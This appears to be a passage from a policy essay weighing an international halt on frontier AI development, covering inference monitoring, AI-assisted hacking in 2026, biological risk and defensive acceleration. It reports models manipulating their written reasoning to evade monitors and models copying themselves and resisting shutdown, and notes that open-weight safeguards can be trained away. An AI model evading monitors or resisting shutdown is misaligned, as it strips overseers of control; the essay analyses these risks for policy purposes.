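Inspectors can monitor inference in two main ways. They can look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they can check that chips run only models from an approved list. Companies already try to detect customers who want help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how complete this monitoring is.

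AI research would be much harder to recognise. OpenAI's researchers mostly use agents to write code, monitor experiments and fix technical problems, which are normal tasks at any software company. A request to make a program run faster looks the same whether the program trains an AI or processes invoices. People still do most of the planning of new research themselves, and that planning leaves no trace in the agents' records for inspectors to find.

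Reading what a model writes while it reasons could help, and OpenAI has relied heavily on this method to monitor its models. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less, because newer models are better at manipulating their written reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. A monitor that works on today's models might therefore fail on the more capable ones that most need monitoring.

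Inspectors could rerun a sample of past requests to check that only approved models were used, so they wouldn't have to judge what each request was for. But the approved list would have to leave out any model that could automate AI research, probably including some of the most popular ones. Checking models and judging requests would both work only on chips that inspectors knew about.

Small clusters would then become much more important. Kimi K3 is slightly too big for the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, but compressing its weights from four bits each to three would shrink them to about 1.05 terabytes, which would fit in the cluster's 1.28 terabytes of memory. If the cluster could produce 10,000 tokens a second, it could run a hundred agents continuously at 100 tokens a second each. Those agents would amount to a sizeable research staff, although they would have no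 other chips for experiments.

What governments would have to do depends on how far the model had spread:

| Who could use the dangerous model | What a halt would have to control besides training |
|---|---|
| Its developer | The developer's servers, security and staff |
| The developer's customers | All of that, plus what customers ask the model to do |
| A few outsiders who had copied the weights | Every cluster those people could reach, and any further copying |
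| Anyone who downloaded the weights | Every cluster in the world big enough to run the model |

Barnett also worries about models that could survive without human help by copying themselves onto computers they find and resisting shutdown. The prototype virus that Clark describes is a primitive step in this direction. A model that could survive this way would not necessarily be able to cause a catastrophe, but a model with both abilities would be extremely hard to stop. According to Barnett, a report from the think tank RAND considered shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Either measure would itself be a disaster, and might still fail because some data centres have shielding.

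### When to stop

Preventing new training is therefore enough only if governments halt it before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. A halt that was practical in 2025 may be much less practical in 2027, even if the treaty has the same wording.

A late start would also bring cheaters closer to their goal. In 2015, negotiators designed the nuclear deal with Iran to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. An AI treaty needs a similar margin. But unlike enriched uranium, a better AI model can speed up work on the next one. A government that broke a treaty signed in 2027 would start with more capable models than one that broke a treaty signed in 2025, so its research would probably go faster.

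Governments could try to restore some of the margin by having companies destroy their newest closed models. But a cheater could then start from the best open-weight model, which is only months behind, and nobody could verify that every company had obeyed. Destroying the models might still be worthwhile, but it could not make up for years of delay.

The main argument for stopping early is that nobody can tell when it will be too late. Governments that wait for clear evidence may get it from a model that is already dangerous. Waiting also gives governments more time to build secret AI facilities, which Scher and colleagues thought probably didn't exist on a large scale in 2025.

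Some researchers think companies should stop even without a treaty. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the situation is now so dangerous that it is not rational to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. He thinks that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. In August, Mowshowitz didn't yet agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Hammond, who favours coordinated slowdowns, thinks several American companies are close to automating the whole research process. He also extended the trend in past release dates, which implied a new frontier model nearly every day by January 2027. This result mainly shows that such trends are unreliable when extended very far.

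People who want to wait before pausing AI development argue that safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the risks of advanced AI with those models to studying human psychology with bacteria. Today's models provide many useful examples of what can go wrong. The need for capable models was a good argument for waiting in 2023, but Amodei now uses it to argue for slowing down. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

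Pachocki gives two reasons to keep improving models for longer. The first is that progress in AI safety has often depended on progress in AI itself. For example, developers could read a model's reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. The second, which he considers the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, is that people will need powerful AI to defend against other AI. Even so, he thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

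The need for defence is a better argument for delaying a halt if other developers will keep advancing anyway. If a halt covered everyone, defenders would face only existing models and whatever people could still get out of them, and they would have more time to use the tools they already had. But if an attacker broke the treaty and secretly trained a stronger model, defenders would be worse off than if they had better AI of their own.

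Waiting to halt AI development would also let people enjoy more of its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who shares that optimism and thinks a takeover is unlikely will see an early halt as a precaution that sacrifices a great deal. But delaying cures will seem a small sacrifice to someone who thinks the next few models might kill everyone, because people could still develop them later if humanity survived.

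The most ambitious reason to wait is that AI might solve the alignment problem itself. The Claude agents' success in April shows that this is plausible. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do such research may not be good enough to solve the hardest problems, while more capable ones would be more dangerous. Before alignment was solved, people would also have to trust the systems' work or find a way to get useful work from systems they could not trust.

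This plan is especially hard to combine with a halt because a dangerous model would probably exist before the halt began. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The reverse is largely true, since both jobs involve designing experiments, training models and working out why they behave as they do. A model good enough to do most alignment research would therefore probably be good enough to help build its successor, and so would meet Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments that waited for such a model before stopping would have to guard its weights and monitor its use from the first day of the halt.

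A partial stop can shift computing power to other models, as happened at OpenAI in August. After the company restricted Astra, the share of chips it used for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59% within a week. Work on other models made up for about 85% of the decline, so OpenAI used nearly as much computing power for this training as before. Restricting the most dangerous model can still reduce the immediate risk, but to gain much time, governments would also have to limit how companies used the freed chips.

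## Misuse and defence while existing models circulate

Even a fully successful halt to frontier development would leave criminals with every model they can download today. They could keep running these models on a few rented chips and improving the software around them. How much this matters depends on what attackers can already do, and on whether defenders would gain or lose if frontier development stopped.

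### AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026

The clearest evidence of misuse comes from computer crime. Many recent attacks involve Artex, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and lets it carry out most of an intrusion, from looking for weak points to copying data. Its developer released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find flaws. Criminals were using it by August, according to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of an alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. Some attackers went from choosing a target to controlling its systems in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

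The Artex case shows that recalling software achieves little once it is public. The developer removed Artex from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Security researchers run some of these panels, so the number of attackers is smaller.

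On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the low cost of these attacks to programs like Artex combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The programs work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they are also noisy and so easy to detect for now. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

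Reports of unauthorised access in Japan have risen steeply. The privacy regulator counted 303 incidents in September and 830 in the first half of October, about five times as many per day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). There were 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. These figures do not separate AI-assisted attacks from others. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Sim and Teo's *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (2026) both attribute many of the attacks to AI tools. AI probably did contribute to the increase, but it may not account for all of it, because one attack on a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports at once.

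On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from Artex to automated attacks in general. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes fairly ordinary hacking at high speed, with people still choosing the targets, and gives no count of incidents. The title sounds more alarming than the contents, but Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" where they mean AI.

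A halt that began in September would have done almost nothing to stop these attacks, because the attackers already had the models they needed, though it might have prevented worse attacks. On 1 December the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that nobody had planted a flaw in the test system for the models to find. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. If that lag holds, criminals will be able to download models this good by about July 2027, unless someone stops open-weight developers from training them.

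### Biological weapons

Public evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons comes from tests rather than attacks. In 2025, Toner judged that developers could already foresee models able to help a novice make a known pathogen. She cited OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool, which described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each strengthened the safeguards on a model they released because they could not rule out that it would give such help.

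A research group called Active Site ran a more direct test in the summer of 2025. It asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks, some with language models and the internet, the others with the internet alone. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the main sequence of tasks, so the models gave no measurable advantage overall. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people in either group completed the main sequence that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

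The trial's result was reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but models have improved a lot since. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, is nearly as capable as GPT-5, which came out the same summer as the trial. Open-weight models can probably now help a novice as much as the best closed models could then, unless their developers kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data. Safeguards in open-weight models are weak protection, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Laboratory work is still difficult in practice, and the trial suggests that this stops most novices whether or not they have AI.

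### Using the time before an ability spreads

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that ability are widely available. If a company's tests revealed a new hacking skill three months before it released the model, and free models caught up six months after the release, defenders would have nine months to prepare.

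For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models before attackers have anything similar, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Many of these measures don't require AI, and she offers them only as a sketch because she isn't an expert in either field.

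She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of free models with a dangerous new ability, and testers can get better at forecasting such abilities. But Pilz and colleagues expect that some dangerous abilities will be discovered only after many people have the model, which would leave no buffer. A buffer can also end early if someone writes better software for a model that is already public.

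In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning of a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put hospitals and water plants at severe risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (2026) reports that the signatories asked governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI, and asked organisations to fix their worst flaws and replace old systems. They expected attacks to become far more widespread in the coming months. The NCSC dates the rise in Britain from September, the month after the letter, which left organisations there little time to replace old systems.

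The buffer for novices and known pathogens has probably run out too. Toner thought it had begun by early 2025, and free models have since surpassed the general capability of that period's best closed models. A halt could not restore the buffer, so governments need screening and disease monitoring whether or not they agree to a halt.

### How a halt would change the buffer

For abilities that free models don't have yet, the effect of a halt depends on its terms. Suppose that defenders use the best closed model and attackers use the best free one. On Epoch AI's index the frontier rises 14 points a year, and free models trail by about six months, so the defenders are 7 points ahead. Two years later, the position might be roughly this:

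| Policy | Best free model | Defenders' lead |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 21 points above today's best closed model | 7 points |
| Ban on exceeding today's best model | Equal to today's best closed model | None |
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, methods improving tenfold a year | Equal to today's best closed model | None |
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, methods improving 1.5-fold a year | Little better than today's best free model | Nearly 7 points |

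The rows with a cap assume that today's best closed model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a developer could train an equally good model within the cap after two years. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about eleven years. A strict halt could therefore extend the buffer for today's most dangerous abilities from several months to several years. A looser halt that let everybody catch up with the leaders would not extend it, but attackers' models would still not advance beyond the leaders' current level.

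The defenders' lead depends on nobody stealing the closed models' weights. It is also smaller than it appears, because criminals already buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

Suppose a software company's products contain 1,000 flaws that today's best closed model could find. Its engineers can fix 100 a month, and free models will match that closed model in six months. Attackers will then be able to find the remaining 400 flaws. If a better closed model arrives every six months and can find another 1,000, the engineers will fall further behind each time.

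Under a ban on exceeding today's best model, attackers would still find those 400 flaws, but no better model would expose more, and the engineers would finish four months later. Under a strict cap, the engineers would probably finish before free models caught up. New products would contain new flaws, but the company could look for these before release, using a model at least as good as the attackers'.

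The halt would hurt the company if its main problem was the quality of its model. A much better model might rewrite the old software to remove whole classes of flaw, or prove mathematically that the new version did what it should. The company might then be safer after one more year of AI progress than after ten years of patching the old software.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders' main problem is acting on what they know. AI has made finding and fixing software flaws much faster. The Linux kernel project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But a patch protects only those who install it, and most victims of the autumn's attacks had weaknesses they could have fixed earlier.

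In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's David Chismon explains that a better model helps attackers sooner because they can easily check whether an attack has worked. Their program either gets in or it doesn't, while defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the defender's business. A person therefore has to approve each risky action, and Chismon thinks defenders can't yet rely on AI that acts by itself. If defenders are limited by how fast people can make decisions, they would gain more from a pause in new attacks than from a better model.

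Pilz and colleagues warn that if someone designs a new pathogen with a biology model, defenders with a better model may still be unable to find a cure quickly. Even if they found one, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Moderna's researchers designed their COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Better AI could have saved very little time at the design stage.

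A halt would help defenders if it stopped attackers from getting new abilities while governments built vaccine factories and stockpiled masks. These projects take years, and today's models are good enough for most of them. But a compute cap would not cover specialised biology models. It would mainly deprive attackers of better general models, which could guide a novice through preparing an attack, and would barely hinder a trained biologist with a specialised design tool.

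The halt could leave people worse off if better general models were about to produce something like a universal flu vaccine or much faster clinical trials. This is possible, and some AI company leaders expect it. But defenders would have to deploy the new medicine before attackers used the same models, and vaccinating a population takes far longer than downloading a model.

### The case for defensive acceleration

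Defensive acceleration is the strategy of speeding up protective technology instead of restricting AI development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called d/acc in November 2023. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, because Buterin wants protection that doesn't depend on trusting one government or company.

Defenders have advantages in software. A company can examine its own source code, which attackers often can't see, and can test a product before anyone can attack it. Each repair can protect every user at almost no extra cost. AI developers can give defenders a new model first, as the signatories of the August letter asked. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, suggests using such models to strengthen systems in advance and improve threat detection. If this works, each new model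 leaves fewer flaws for the next one to find, and a halt would interrupt that process.

Strong encryption spread despite American export controls and now protects nearly every bank payment and private message. People would be less safe if the controls had worked, which is also a reason for caution about restricting the spread of existing AI models.

The argument that a halt would concentrate power is at least as important. A halt would give officials a say over who may use the world's AI chips and leave the best models with the companies that already own them. A small country or a hospital would then depend on those companies for protection, while a freely available model would let it defend itself without sending its secrets abroad. People who distrust their governments may reasonably prefer having more hackers to such a concentration of power.

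Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than their treaty does. That is much less clear if the alternative to a halt is several more years of competition between models of roughly equal ability.

Some technologies favour attackers however much defenders spend. Pilz and colleagues cite research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that the balance between attack and defence varies greatly between weapons and that missiles probably favour the attacker. Encryption favours the defender, so we can learn little about pathogens from its history. Buterin accepts that some fields favour attackers but argues that strong defences in other fields can compensate. A country with good hospitals and secure computers can survive many kinds of attack, but Buterin's argument fails if a single successful attack in the weakest field can kill millions of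 people.

Scher and colleagues' main objection is that defence against a misaligned superintelligence would come too late. People usually learn to defend themselves by surviving earlier attacks, and MIRI does not expect humanity to survive an attack by a misaligned superintelligence.

Toner takes a similar view of this limit, though she favours adaptation over restriction against misuse. Societies have a lot of experience with criminals who gain more powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than people. She is therefore much less hopeful that adaptation would work against a loss of control. She also doubts that it would cope if several new kinds of misuse emerged within a few years, on top of economic and political upheaval. A halt or slowdown would make that situation less likely, so her case for adaptation gives even someone who worries only about criminals some reason to slow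 the frontier.

### Combining the two

Buterin has combined defensive technology with a possible pause. His January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, as summarised by Coinlive, makes two proposals for AI safety. The first is to hold users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm. The second, which he would turn to only if legal responsibility seemed too weak, is a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale computer hardware. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution* reports that he suggested cutting the world's available computing power by as much as 99% for one or two years to give humanity time to prepare.

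His design is meant to limit the power of whoever controls the switch. Industrial AI machines would contain a chip that stopped them unless it received fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one company or country and spare the others. Ordinary people's computers would have no such chip.

This soft pause would be harder on defenders than the halt MIRI proposes, because it would stop most large computers from running models as well as training them. Pilz and colleagues point out that defenders can win by running more copies, even if their models are no better than the attackers'. If a criminal group with sixteen H100s can run a hundred agents, a security company with 100,000 H100s can run more than 600,000. A 99% cut would leave the company with about 6,000 agents, while criminals who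 used gaming computers would lose none. The company would still be far ahead, but it would find and fix flaws much more slowly during the years Buterin wants to spend on preparation.

A ban on training would leave those chips free for defence. Companies could use their former training clusters to search common software for flaws, and governments could pay them to do so for hospitals and water companies that can't afford it. In cybersecurity, the two strategies mostly complement each other, because the halt would give defenders time and their work would reduce the harm from models that the halt leaves in circulation.

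MIRI's draft treaty and Buterin's strategy conflict over new models built for defence. A security company might want to train an existing model to find security flaws, using much more than the 10²³ FLOP that the draft allows. The treaty's technical body could grant an exemption, but a model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack. The developer would have to keep the model's weights secret and choose its customers carefully. These precautions would be sensible, but they would also leave the best defensive tools with a few organisations, which Buterin's strategy is meant to avoid.
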